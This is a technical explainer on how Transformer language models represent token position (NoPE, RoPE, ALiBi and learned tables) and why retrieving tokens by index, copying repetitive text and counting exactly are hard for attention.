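With a causal mask, NoPE came within 0.05 of a learned table on the Pile, a large collection of English text. NoPE was always slightly worse, but the gap stayed below 0.2 at every model size from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters and every input length from 256 to 2,048 tokens. ALiBi's lead over NoPE grew with input length, from 0.33 at 256 tokens to 0.81 at 2,048. Without the mask, NoPE failed completely.

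Haviv and colleagues then trained probes to predict each token's index (0 to 1,023) from its vector in each layer. The first layer of the NoPE model contained no usable position information. Within four layers, the probe did better on this model than on the ALiBi model, and by the middle layers it did about as well as on the model with a learned table. Its predictions were most accurate near the start of a text and became less precise later on.

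To check that the model uses each token's index, they shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen one and measured the loss on that token. The loss rose from about 4 to about 11, roughly what the model would get by guessing evenly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens (10.8 in natural logarithms). This shows that the model needs word order, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses the index, since shuffling also changes which words are next to each other.

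Haviv and colleagues conjectured that causal attention lets a model estimate how many tokens precede each position. For example, if the first token has a mark that no other token has, a head that attends evenly to all *n* tokens so far returns that mark with strength 1/*n*. The feed-forward network must then convert 1/*n* into *n*. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* notes that the proof that a NoPE model can recover the index relies on the universal approximation theorem, which allows networks of any size, and describes this as a practical limitation.

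### Position in the size of an average

A special first token is not strictly necessary for a model to have position information. Chi, Fan and colleagues found position information in an untrained model with random weights and random input vectors (*Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, 2023).

Random initial weights produce very small attention scores. With GPT-2's width of 768, 12 heads and initial weights of standard deviation 0.02, the scaled scores have a variance of about 0.008, so the softmax spreads its weight almost evenly. The output for the *m*-th token is therefore close to a plain average of *m* independent random vectors. And the variance of an average of *m* independent quantities is 1/*m* of the variance of one, which gives every entry of the output the variance

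$$\mathrm{Var}(o_m)=\frac{d^2\sigma^4}{m},$$

where *d* is the width and σ the standard deviation of the initial weights. Later tokens get shorter vectors, so the length of a vector encodes its position.

This signal survives layer normalization because the model adds the average to the token's own vector before normalizing, and that vector has the same variance, σ², at every position. With the numbers above, the average makes up 96% of the combined variance at the 10th token and 32% at the 512th, so the proportions still vary with position after rescaling.

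Chi and colleagues measured how much of this position information a probe can read. On inputs of 512 tokens, the probe's error on the untrained model was between 40 and 100 positions and fell as the number of layers grew. Always guessing the middle gives an average error of 128 positions, so the probe was better than guessing but far from exact. In a trained NoPE model, the lowest layer followed the predicted decline closely, while the higher layers deviated from it.

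The argument assumes that the input tokens are all different, which Chi and colleagues list as one of its limitations. If a text repeats a single token and nothing marks its start, a NoPE model has no position information in any layer.

### Position in the similarity of neighbours

Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, located position information in a different property of the same averages. The outputs for tokens *m* and *m* + 1 average almost the same set of vectors, so they should be more alike than outputs further apart. For even weights and perpendicular input vectors of equal length, the cosine similarity between the averages of the first *m* and the first *n* vectors, with *m* < *n*, is

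$$\cos(a_m,a_n)=\frac{1/n}{\sqrt{1/m}\,\sqrt{1/n}}=\sqrt{m/n}.$$

Token 10 has a similarity of 0.95 with token 9 and 0.71 with token 5. A head that compares vectors could use this difference to tell which tokens are close.

To test this, Zuo and colleagues trained small six-layer NoPE models on four tasks that depend on position, such as reversing a number or finding where a digit first occurs. They scored each layer by how often the nearer of two earlier tokens was more similar to the current token, where chance is 0.5. Averaged over the tasks, the models scored 0.54 on the input vectors, 0.89 after the first layer, 0.98 after the third and 0.82 after the last. The same score computed from vector lengths, the signal of Chi and colleagues, was 0.95 after the first layer but only 0.61 after the last.

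Probes gave a similar ranking. On inputs of 32 tokens, a probe given only each vector's similarity to the last token's vector had a typical error of 11% to 20% of the input length, or about 3.5 to 6.5 tokens. With the variance alone, the error was 20% to 28%. Yet trained models solved the position tasks almost perfectly, which an error of several tokens would not allow. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the two signals together probably do not explain what the models do.

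### How the precision fades

Both signals depend on how much one more token changes an average, and that change shrinks as the text gets longer.

| Neighbouring positions | Relative change in 1/*n* | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | 9% | 0.953 |
| 100 and 101 | 1% | 0.995 |
| 1,000 and 1,001 | 0.1% | 0.9995 |

The task is even harder for a network that reads the value 1/*n* directly, because the absolute difference between consecutive values is about 1/*n*². It is 0.009 between positions 10 and 11 and 0.000001 between positions 1,000 and 1,001.

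Noise sets a limit well before that. If the 768 entries of a vector are independent random numbers, an estimate of their variance has a standard error of √(2/768), or about 5%. The variances at neighbouring positions differ by less than 5% from about the 20th token onwards, and at the 1,000th token a 5% error amounts to 50 positions. This estimate is for a single vector in an untrained model, and training can produce a cleaner signal. The probes of Haviv and colleagues also became less precise with distance from the start. Chi and colleagues likewise attribute that result to the variance flattening, and expect trouble with late positions in very long inputs.

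The mask has a similar effect in models with RoPE. Suppose a head's score depends only on the offset, as *f*(*i* − *j*). The softmax still divides by a sum over all the tokens so far,

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{f(i-j)}}{\sum_{d=0}^{i}e^{f(d)}},$$

and this sum gains a term with every token. It changes quickly at first and then settles if distant tokens add little. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured how much of the variation in attention the index explains beyond the offset. In Llama-3.2-3B this share was 30% for the first five tokens, 8% for the next seven, 3% up to the 25th token and 0.3% beyond the 200th. Qwen and Mistral models showed the same decline.

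Removing the mask cut the average effect by 65% to 91%, depending on the model. Part of the remainder comes from the first token, which attends only to itself and so has the same vector in every text that opens with the same start marker. RoPE models therefore have rough information about position near the beginning of a text, and much less later on. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) derives another consequence of the mask, a bias towards the start of the input that is stronger in deeper models. Early tokens feed into the averages of all later ones, and their influence grows with each layer.

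A previous-token head only has to rank the nearest tokens by recency, which requires much less information than an exact index. First-layer heads that average over about 50 tokens could support this ranking equally well anywhere in the text.

### Sentences that start at the wrong index

GPT-2 tolerates a blurred table and can infer order from the mask, but Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) found in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* that models with learned absolute encodings still depend heavily on the table. They gave the models ordinary sentences but took the position vectors from further down the table, so that a sentence might occupy indices 101 to 110 with no text before it. The models did worse, even though all distances within the sentence stayed the same. The researchers kept the start token at its usual index and added a separator before the sentence, because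 the models did even worse without these.

In their example, GPT-2 medium predicts "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but predicts "the" when the position vectors are shifted by about ten places.

The larger tests covered 11 models from four families: RoBERTa, BART, GPT-2 and OPT, a series of language models from Meta.

- **Grammar.** The models had to assign a lower perplexity to the grammatical sentence in each of 67,000 pairs. Accuracy fell sharply with the shift for every family except RoBERTa. In GPT-2, more than 70% of the sentences had their best perplexity at zero shift.
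- **Prompted tasks.** Five OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters answered questions from six datasets at shifts of up to 1,000. With five worked examples in the prompt, performance dropped by 2% to 40%, and without examples it dropped more. The larger models were no more robust and often less so.
- **Fine-tuning.** Models trained further on a task at one shift did worse at other shifts. Training and testing at the same non-zero shift was also worse than using no shift at all.

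The damage was erratic. OPT-13B did best on one dataset at a shift of 300, and for some prompts a shift of 1,000 gave better results than no shift. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model would have to see words in every position to learn distances that hold everywhere, and that ordinary training data does not provide this.

For causal models, they also point to a mismatch between the position table and the causal mask. In training, a token with the position vector of index 100 normally has 100 tokens before it, so the table and the mask agree. In the shifted test they disagree, and the later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training. RoBERTa has no causal mask to conflict with the table, which fits its robustness, but BART's encoder has no causal mask either, and BART's performance still dropped.

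Models can tolerate blurred position vectors but not shifted ones because blurring causes smaller errors. Averaging in runs of ten moves a token's position vector by at most 4.5 places along the curve, while a shift of 300 moves it to a distant part. A head that uses the table only to find the right neighbourhood will still work after the averaging but fail after the shift. The shift in the France example is only about ten places, but the relative error is large because the first word has two tokens before it and receives the position vector of a token with about eleven before it. At index 500, a shift of ten places would change the signal from the mask by only 2%.

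The shifted tests show that the learned codes do not work as pure distance markers. They do not show that these models misread a sentence in the middle of an ordinary document, where the preceding text is present and the table and the mask agree. Shifting has no effect on RoPE or ALiBi, because it leaves every offset unchanged.

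## Retrieving a token by its index or its distance

A previous-token head always attends to the token one place back. Many tasks instead need a token whose location changes from one input to the next, such as the 37th bit of a string or the third name in a list. How hard it is for a Transformer to retrieve that token depends on how the task identifies it.

### Content, index and offset

In "The red fox jumps over the gray fox", the word "over" can be located by content (the token after "jumps"), by index (token 4, counting from 0) or by offset (two places before "gray"). Adding "Yesterday" at the front changes the index to 5 but doesn't affect the other two. Inserting "old" before "gray" changes the offset to three, but "over" still follows "jumps".

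Attention is good at finding a token by its content because its scores compare vectors built from content. A head that retrieves the token after "jumps" can use the same query at every position in a text of any length, provided that a previous-token head has already marked each token with the one before it.

To retrieve a token by its index, attention needs a position signal in both the query and the key. With learned or sinusoidal absolute encodings, each key contains its own position vector, so the query has to contain a match for the vector of the wanted index. If the task always asks for the same index, training can store that match in the weights. If the index varies, the model must first work out which index it needs, then produce a match accurate enough to score that position above its neighbours.

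RoPE makes a fixed offset easy and an index hard. For a fixed offset, a head can use the same query at every position, as RoPE's previous-token heads do. For an index, suppose all keys are the same vector *k*, and consider one coordinate pair with frequency θ. To attend to index *t* from index *m*, the head needs the query $R((t-m)\theta)k$, because the score for a key at index *n* is then

$$\big(R((t-m)\theta)k\big)^\top R((n-m)\theta)\,k=|k|^2\cos\big((n-t)\theta\big),$$

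which peaks at *n* = *t*. This query depends on *m*, so the head has to know its own index, and RoPE never writes the index into the vector from which the head computes its query.

A varying offset causes a similar problem. A head can learn to look two tokens back with one rotation, but looking back by the length of the input requires a different rotation for each length, and the model has to determine which one applies.

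Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Addressing in Language Models via Contextualized Equivariant Positional Encoding*, argue that current schemes neglect the task of finding a token by its position. Many schemes favour nearby tokens by a fixed rule that is the same for every text. Language modelling gives designers little reason to change this, because the meaning of a sentence depends more on its words than on their exact places. Zhu and colleagues make this argument to motivate their own scheme, but earlier experiments on arithmetic had already suggested the same weakness.

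### Running parity

Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic (2024), in *Your Context Is Not an Array*, trace failures on a simple arithmetic task to the lookup the task requires. They recognize only two kinds of addressing, content-based and index-based, and count any retrieval by position as index-based.

The parity of a bit string is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. For the string 1 0 1 0 0 1 1, the running parities are 1 1 0 0 0 1 0. Each running parity depends only on the previous one, which the model has just written, and on the next input bit. Combining the two is trivial, so the difficulty should be finding the right bit.

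If a start symbol precedes the *n* bits and a separator follows them, the model writes the *i*-th parity while reading the token at index *n* + *i*. To do this, it needs the bit at index *i*, which is always *n* places back. This offset stays the same within one problem but changes with the length of the string.

Ebrahimi and colleagues fine-tuned BLOOMZ-560M (ALiBi), Pythia-410M (RoPE) and OPT-350M (learned absolute encodings) on strings of 10 to 20 bits and tested them on strings of up to 60 bits. When BLOOMZ wrote all the running parities after the string, it generalized to other lengths hardly better than when it gave only the final parity.

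The model generalized perfectly when each parity came directly after its bit, so that the example became 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 0. In this format, the current bit is always the last token and the previous parity is the token before it. The arithmetic is the same in both formats, so the lookup must cause the failure in the other format. The other two models gave similar results.

They also estimated how much each input token influenced each output for a 40-bit string. For the first 20 outputs, the influence came from the correct bits. After the 20th, the pattern was scrambled. The model could therefore retrieve a bit by its position at the lengths it had trained on, but this ability did not extend to longer strings.

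### Markers that turn an index into content

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested whether content addressing could replace the failing lookup by putting a random English word before every bit and the same word before the matching parity. They drew new words for every problem and never used a word twice within a string. To find the fifth bit, the model only has to find the earlier copy of the fifth word and read the token after it.

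With these markers, BLOOMZ solved strings of up to 60 bits perfectly after training on 10 to 20. It did almost as well when it had to write the marker words itself, which means copying them from the input in the right order. Four altered versions of the markers failed on longer strings:

| Markers | What the change removes |
|---|---|
| Consecutive numbers | Familiar markers: 21 and above never occurred in training |
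| The same symbol before every bit | Any difference between one marker and another |
| Random words that differ between input and answer | The match between a bit and its parity |
| Ten colour names in a repeating cycle | Uniqueness: in a long string, each colour marks several bits |

The single-symbol version failed, so markers must do more than give the model extra tokens for storing intermediate results. The unmatched words also failed, so making every bit distinguishable is not enough either. The numbers are in effect an absolute position encoding written as text, and they failed in the same way as a position table with untrained rows.

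Placing a marker before every second or third bit worked almost as well as placing one before every bit, but the benefit began to fade when markers were more than five bits apart. The model can therefore count a few places from a known point, even when it can't locate a bit by its index in the whole string.

A model trained with English words as markers did worse when tested with numbers, so it had not learned a fully general matching rule. Markers did not help models that started from random weights, even with twice as much training. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that a model has to search the whole text for the marker and then move to the token beside it, and that the second step may carry over to longer inputs only if the model learned it from ordinary text. All three models are small, so the experiments don't show whether larger models need the markers.

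The same idea worked for addition. When matching markers labelled the digits with the same place value in both numbers and in the answer, models trained on numbers of 5 to 10 digits could add numbers of up to 14 digits.

### Copying text that repeats

Copying looks like the simplest use of an index, because the *k*-th output token is the *k*-th input token. A model can also copy by content, as induction heads do, by matching the last few tokens it wrote to the input. This works if those tokens occur only once in the input. Otherwise it fails for the same reason as the colour markers.

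Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, tested this on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models had to reproduce strings made from two symbols, or turn a list of measurements into a Python list. All three failed on a substantial share of inputs far shorter than their context windows, and accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer strings. Fine-tuning an open model, Qwen3-8B, on binary copying did not fix the problem.

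Wen and colleagues also repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then flipped each symbol with some probability. The fewer blocks the flips altered, the less often the models copied the string exactly. Because the experiment directly controlled the amount of repetition, this is strong evidence that repetition causes the errors.

It is weaker evidence that the models confuse one place with another. In a perfectly periodic string, a match at the wrong repetition still predicts the right next symbol, so a model can fail only by stopping too early or too late. Some of the failures could therefore be errors in counting the repetitions. When a few blocks contain a flipped symbol, a model that matches the wrong block leaves out a flip or adds one that was not there.

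RoPE helps little with copying by position. As in the parity task, the distance from each output token to its source depends on the input's length, so no fixed rotation works for all inputs.

### Copying across an unfamiliar distance

Longer test inputs contain both new positions and new distances. To separate the two, *Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) kept every sequence at 256 tokens and changed only the distance between a passage and its copy.

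The sequences consist mostly of random numbers. A marker token indicates that the model must copy the ten tokens before it, and a later marker shows where the copy starts. The delay is the number of positions between the two markers. Eight-layer models were trained on delays of 15 to 25, then tested on other delays up to 120.

Every index from 0 to 255 occurs in training, so the test contains no new positions and, for RoPE, no new rotation angles. The only difference is that the correct token is at a distance where it never appeared during training.

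Nevermann and Gros describe three steps that would solve the task:

1. Find the previous marker.
2. Work out how many tokens the model has already copied.
3. Count back from the marker to the right source token.

Suppose the first marker is at index *c* and the delay is *d*. The source tokens are at indices *c* − 10 to *c* − 1, and the second marker is at *c* + *d*. To write the first token of the copy, the model reads the second marker and needs the token *d* + 10 places back. For each later token, the reading position and the source both move one place to the right, so the distance remains *d* + 10. In training, this distance was always between 25 and 35. A model could therefore learn these few distances separately, without any of the three steps, and copy perfectly as long as the delay stayed within the training range.

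The three schemes tested, RoPE, ALiBi and NoPE, all reached high accuracy at the trained delays. At delays outside that range, NoPE did best and RoPE did worst. The order was the same in a harder version of the task, in which the model copies only the even numbers, so the distance to the source varies with the number of odd tokens to skip.

RoPE may do worst because it makes fixed distances easy to learn. A model with NoPE can't attend directly to "30 places back", so training may push it towards finding the marker and working from there. This explanation is untested, since Nevermann and Gros did not examine the models' attention patterns. Their suggestion that the models have trouble resolving the distance to the previous marker is also a conjecture.

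Models trained on delays from 0 up to a maximum of 5, 10, 20, 30 or 50 handled more unseen delays as the maximum rose, but the gain was smaller than the increase in training range. With RoPE, training on both versions of the task at once mostly worsened performance on each at unseen delays. With NoPE and ALiBi, it often helped at moderately unfamiliar delays and hurt at larger ones.

NoPE's advantage depends on model size. With narrower vectors, NoPE models struggled to learn the copying task even at the trained delays, while RoPE and ALiBi remained much more stable. The main results show the best of five training runs, chosen by accuracy over all tested delays. This favours schemes whose results vary more between runs, though Nevermann and Gros report that the runs differed little. The evidence is limited to small models and random numbers.

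### Order signals in pretrained models

Fetching the third item of a list is different from fetching the token at index 3, because the list may start anywhere in the prompt and its items may be several tokens long. Even with a perfect token index, the model would still need the order of the items.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that language models store such an order. When a text states which thing is in which box, a small set of directions in the models' internal vectors encodes whether an entity came first, second or third. Changing the vectors along these directions changes which thing the model retrieves.

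Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, measured how precise this order signal is in longer lists. Suppose a prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and asks what Tim loves. They ran the model on this prompt but replaced the last token's residual-stream vector at one layer with the corresponding vector from a second prompt, which paired Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asked what Ann loves.

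The model's answer then depends on what the transplanted vector contains. The model answers "jam" if the vector stands for "the second group", "ale" if it stands for "Ann", and "pie" if it points directly to the word "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

With 20 groups in the prompt, position determined Gemma 2 2B's answer almost entirely when the transplanted vector stood for the first or last groups. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the right one, so a blurred signal remained. The same pattern appeared in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

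They described the combined effect with a formula for the score of group *i*:

$$Y_i=w_{\mathrm{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big)+w_{\mathrm{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\}+w_{\mathrm{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The positional term is a bell curve whose width σ changes along the list, while the other two terms each add to the score of only one group. The weights *w* and the width σ are fitted to the model's behaviour. The formula's predictions scored about 0.95 for similarity to Gemma 2 2B's answer distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. A rule that always chose the group at the positional index scored 0.44, which is lower than the 0.50 from spreading the probability evenly over all groups.

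Positional information weakens further in long texts. When the researchers spread 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the groups, almost none remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

The models answer ordinary questions of this kind well because the names and objects identify the right group, which makes up for the blurred order signal. When a question gives only a number, the models don't have those cues.

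### Asking for the nth item

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *The Position Curse*, tested pretrained models on lists of 5, 10 or 20 letters or words. In some questions, the model had to give the item at a certain place, counted from the start, the end or another item. In others, it had to give the place of a named item. Each prompt included three solved examples to show the format and whether to count from 0 or 1.

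Models were much more accurate when counting from the start of a list than from the end. In lists of 20, the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 found the *n*th item from the start 83.9% of the time, but the *n*th from the end only 16.1% of the time. The 2-billion version scored 22.9% and 5.8%, where random guessing would score 5%. Larger models also made mistakes when counting from the end. Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning switched off, gave the wrong answer 27% of the time when asked for the second-to-last of four letters.

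The 9-billion version was always right when asked how many items a list contained, so miscounting the list does not explain these errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model tags each item with its place as it reads, which is enough to give the length or find the third item. Finding the third item from the end also requires a subtraction. They add that RoPE makes the subtraction hard because it writes no position into the residual stream.

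That can't be the whole explanation, because finding the third item from the start also requires a place signal in the residual stream, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found an order signal there in models with RoPE. Training data also matter. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on about 70,000 examples that emphasized backward and relative questions, using LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weights. They then tested it on Python list indexing, which was not the focus of the training. Accuracy on backward indexing rose from 17% to 71% with the position encoding unchanged. Overall accuracy rose from 32% to 71%, but reached only 44% on expressions that use one list item as the index of another.

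Larger models did better when they could write out their reasoning. With up to 256 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B improved from 63% to 94% on lists of 20 letters, with most of the gain on backward questions about items in the middle. Small Qwen3.5 models gained little or did slightly worse. A model that writes out its reasoning can number the items first, which turns the index into content that attention can match.

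Recent models do very well on MRCR (Multi-Round Co-reference Resolution), the main long-context test that depends partly on position. According to Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025), the task first appeared in Google's Gemini 1.5 report, and OpenAI later published its own version. A long conversation contains two, four or eight identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the answer to a particular one, such as the third.

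The table gives scores on the eight-request version for OpenAI's models and Meta's reported MRCR scores for its own models. Each column covers a range of conversation lengths in tokens.

| Model | 256,000–512,000 | 512,000–1 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 | 73.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 96.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 66.3 | 55.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 98.5 | 98.1 |

OpenAI published its figures in September 2026 and reported each model's best score across all levels of reasoning effort. The Muse Spark scores come from Meta's product page for *Muse Spark 1.3*, and the newer model ran at its maximum reasoning setting.

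MRCR requires much less from a position signal than retrieving a token by its index does. The model can find the matching requests by their content, then has to order at most eight of them, and it can write out the count. Wen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested models from before September 2026, so their results do not show whether GPT-6 Astra or Muse Spark 1.3 would still fail to copy a repetitive string or to name the second-to-last letter without reasoning.

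## Why averaging makes exact counting hard

Retrieving a token by its position requires a signal that distinguishes positions, while counting requires a total over the whole input. Attention does not compute that total. Softmax weights sum to one, so a head returns an average of the values it reads. An average can show what proportion of the tokens match, but inputs of different lengths can have the same proportion and different counts.

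### Doubling the input leaves the average unchanged

In "The red fox jumps over the gray fox", two of the eight tokens are "fox". If the sentence appears twice in a row, four of sixteen are. Suppose a model has neither a causal mask nor a position encoding. Every token in the doubled text has a twin with the same score, so the sums above and below the fraction line both double:

$$\frac{\sum_j 2e^{s_j}v_j}{\sum_l 2e^{s_l}}=\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}v_j}{\sum_l e^{s_l}}$$

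The feed-forward networks process each token separately, so matching tokens stay identical in every layer. The model therefore gives the same output for both texts, although every count has doubled. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan et al., 2024) uses this argument to show that such a model can compute proportions but not counts. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino et al., 2024) makes the same point with the strings "10" and "1100".

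A causal mask breaks the symmetry, because tokens in the first copy cannot attend to the second. The mask does not help when the input repeats a single token, because every average is then the same.

### Recovering the count from one marked token

The argument fails if one token occurs exactly once in every input. For example, if the first token carries a unique mark, a head that attends evenly to all *n* tokens returns the mark with strength 1/*n*, the same signal that a NoPE model could use to work out its position. The head also returns *k*/*n* for the *k* tokens to be counted, and dividing this by 1/*n* gives *k*. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) uses the mark to define the length of an input as 1 divided by the average of a first-position marker.

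Dividing *k*/*n* by 1/*n* would give *k*, but a feed-forward network with ReLU units, which compute max(0, *x*), cannot divide exactly. It can only compute functions made of straight pieces. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, avoid the division by turning the count into a position. Their two-layer Transformer decides whether a bit string contains an odd number of ones. Its position encoding gives the token at index *i* the number *i*/*n* and an entry that alternates between +1 and −1. After the first head has averaged the input, the feed-forward network computes at every token

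$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\max(0,k-i-1)-2\max(0,k-i)+\max(0,k-i+1)\Big],$$

which is 1/*n* at the token whose index equals *k* and 0 everywhere else. In the second layer, one head favours even indices and another favours odd ones, and the difference between their outputs shows on which kind of index the 1/*n* lies.

The string 1 0 1 0 0 1 1 has four ones, and *n* is 8 including the start token, so the head returns 4/8 and 1/8. The feed-forward network marks index 4, which is even, so the parity is 0.

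Chiang and Cholak implemented the construction, and it classified random strings of up to 1,000 bits without error. It depends on an unusual position encoding, because computing *i*/*n* requires knowing the input length before the first layer. The transformer in *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) also works with averages. For example, it compares the mean of the bits with 1/(2*n*) to detect strings that contain no ones.

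### A gap of 1/*n* between neighbouring counts

If *k* grows by one, *k*/*n* grows by 1/*n*. That increase is 0.1 in an input of 10 tokens and 0.001 in an input of 1,000, and the model has to store it in a number format with limited precision.

Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 0.5 and 1, its numbers are 1/256 apart, so neighbouring fractions in that range start to round to the same number once the input is longer than 256 tokens. At 1,000 tokens, the fractions for counts of 698, 699, 700 and 701 all round to the same number. In float16, the other common 16-bit format, which has eleven significant digits, this starts at about 2,000 tokens.

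Small counts are easier to tell apart because these formats have finer steps near zero. If an entry of the vector holds only the fraction, counts up to about 128 stay distinct in bfloat16 at any input length. Small counts lose this advantage if the entry also holds a 1 from another part of the model, because bfloat16 numbers just above 1 are 1/128 apart. A model could also spread the count over several entries with different rounding errors, so the format makes exact counting harder but does not set an absolute limit.

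The small gap also affects how confident a model can be. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) proves that Transformers with soft attention cannot reach perfect cross-entropy on parity. Cross-entropy measures how much probability a model puts on the right answer. The reason, as Chiang and Cholak explain, is that changing one input symbol changes the output by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/*n*. In their own construction, the number that decides the answer is

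$$s=(-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2}$$

for even *n*, where *c* is a constant of the attention scores. With *c* = 1 and *n* = 1,000, *s* is about 0.0000015 in size. The model's probability for the right answer is then 0.5000004, which either 16-bit format rounds to exactly one half.

Layer normalization can rescale such a small number to a usable size, and Chiang and Cholak prove that it can bring the cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero. But the proof holds only for normalization without the small constant that every practical implementation adds to avoid dividing by zero. With the constant, their model's cross-entropy again rose towards that of a random guess as the strings grew.

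### Inputs that end in the same vector

Barbero and colleagues study the last token's final-layer vector, which a language model uses to predict the next token. If two inputs with different counts produce the same vector, the model must give the same answer to both, and at least one answer will be wrong.

Barbero and colleagues compare a sequence with a copy in which the last token appears once more. If all attention scores lie between −*B* and *B*, no token in a sequence of *n* tokens can receive more than $e^{2B}/n$ of the attention weight, so the extra token's influence on the average vanishes as the input grows. They prove that the final vectors for the two sequences then become arbitrarily close, which they call representational collapse.

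The theorem assumes that position information fades to zero with distance. Barbero and colleagues name RoPE as an example, but RoPE's rotations do not fade with distance, so the proof does not cover RoPE as it stands. They also show that the assumption matters. When the scores are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on for one input and 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for the other, the two sets of attention weights stay apart at every length.

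The evidence for models with RoPE therefore comes from measurements on Gemma 7B. Barbero and colleagues asked it to count the ones in a sequence of ones, then added another one and measured how much the last layer's vector changed. At around 50 tokens, the change was close to the smallest the number format can represent. With randomly chosen digits, the change shrank more slowly. In a copying task, putting a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well separated, so the loss of separation depends on long runs of identical tokens as well as on length.

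Barbero and colleagues also gave Gemini 1.5, a much larger model, four counting tasks, such as adding up a row of ones or counting how often a word occurs in a sentence. Its errors grew quickly with input length, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step work. Once a sum had about 100 ones or more, the model was likely to answer "100". They take this as a sign that it estimated the size of the input instead of counting.

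### One dimension for every token

Yehudai and colleagues study how the difficulty of counting depends on the input length *n*, the vocabulary size *m* and the width *d* of the token vectors. In their main task, Query Count, the model must output the number of times the last token occurs in the input.

If *d* is at least *m*, each vocabulary entry can be embedded as a 1 in its own dimension and zeros elsewhere. A head that attends evenly to all tokens then produces a histogram of the input. For the fox sentence, the histogram has 2/8 in the "fox" dimension and 1/8 for each of the other six tokens. A feed-forward network of width *d* reads off the entry for the last token. Yehudai and colleagues write the histogram as a sum, but a softmax head returns the mean, so an exact count also requires *n*, for instance from a marked token.

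If *d* is smaller than *m*, the token vectors cannot all be perpendicular, and other tokens leak into the count. Suppose a text contains *c* copies of token 2 and *n* − *c* copies of token 1, whose unit-length vectors have a dot product *A*. Reading the histogram in the direction of token 2 gives

$$c+(n-c)\,A.$$

The Welch bound implies that when *m* is at least 2*d*, some pair of tokens has a dot product of at least $1/\sqrt{2d-1}$ in absolute value. Yehudai and colleagues choose *n* = *d* and *c* = *n*/2, which makes the error about 0.35√*n*. For a fixed width, the same formula gives an error proportional to *n*.

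GPT-2 small has a width of 768 and a vocabulary of about 50,000, so some pair of its token embeddings must overlap by at least 0.036. In a text with 500 copies of each of those two tokens, the histogram count would be off by 18. This is the worst case, because in varied text the overlaps have different signs and partly cancel.

### Attending only to the matches

A model can also count by letting the last token attend only to its own copies. Yehudai and colleagues call this method CountAttend. It works even when *d* is much smaller than *m*, as long as *d* exceeds the logarithm of *m*. Suppose the last token occurs *c* times in total. A matching token gets the score *T*, and any other token gets at most *JT*, where *J* is the largest dot product between two different token vectors. The last token's weight on itself is then about

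$$\alpha_n\approx\frac{1}{c+(n-c)\,e^{-T(1-J)}}.$$

For a large enough *T*, this is almost exactly 1/*c*. The method needs only one entry from the position encoding, which is 1 for the last token and 0 for all others, so that the head can retrieve this weight. To keep the leakage from the other tokens below half a count, *T* must be at least ln(2*n*)/(1 − *J*), which is about 15 for *n* = 1,000 and *J* = 0.5.

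The feed-forward network must then turn 1/*c* back into *c*. Yehudai and colleagues build it from four ReLU units per possible count, so its width grows in proportion to *n*. They also state that any such network needs width at least proportional to *n*, because 1/*x* curves so much that the network needs a new straight piece at least every three counts.

That lower bound does not hold as stated. The inequality behind it fails at a count of 4, and larger counts need fewer pieces. For example, a single straight line, −8500*x* + 184.7, stays within 0.31 of the right answer for all sixteen counts from 85 to 100. The number of pieces needed for an error below one half grows only like √*n*, so it is about 30 for an input of 1,000 tokens and about 1,000 for a million.

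The greater difficulty is the precision of this network's input. As when a network reads a position from 1/*n*, neighbouring values are very close together. At counts near 1,000, the network must magnify their differences about a million times, and these differences are smaller than bfloat16 can resolve.

### How large the weights must be

Yehudai and colleagues then ask whether any design can avoid these drawbacks at a fixed width. They compare two inputs that end with the same query token. In one, the query follows *N* copies of itself, and in the other it follows *N* copies of a different token, so the correct answers differ by *N*. If the two tokens have nearly the same vector and the network cannot magnify small differences enough, its outputs for the two inputs will be too close for both to be right.

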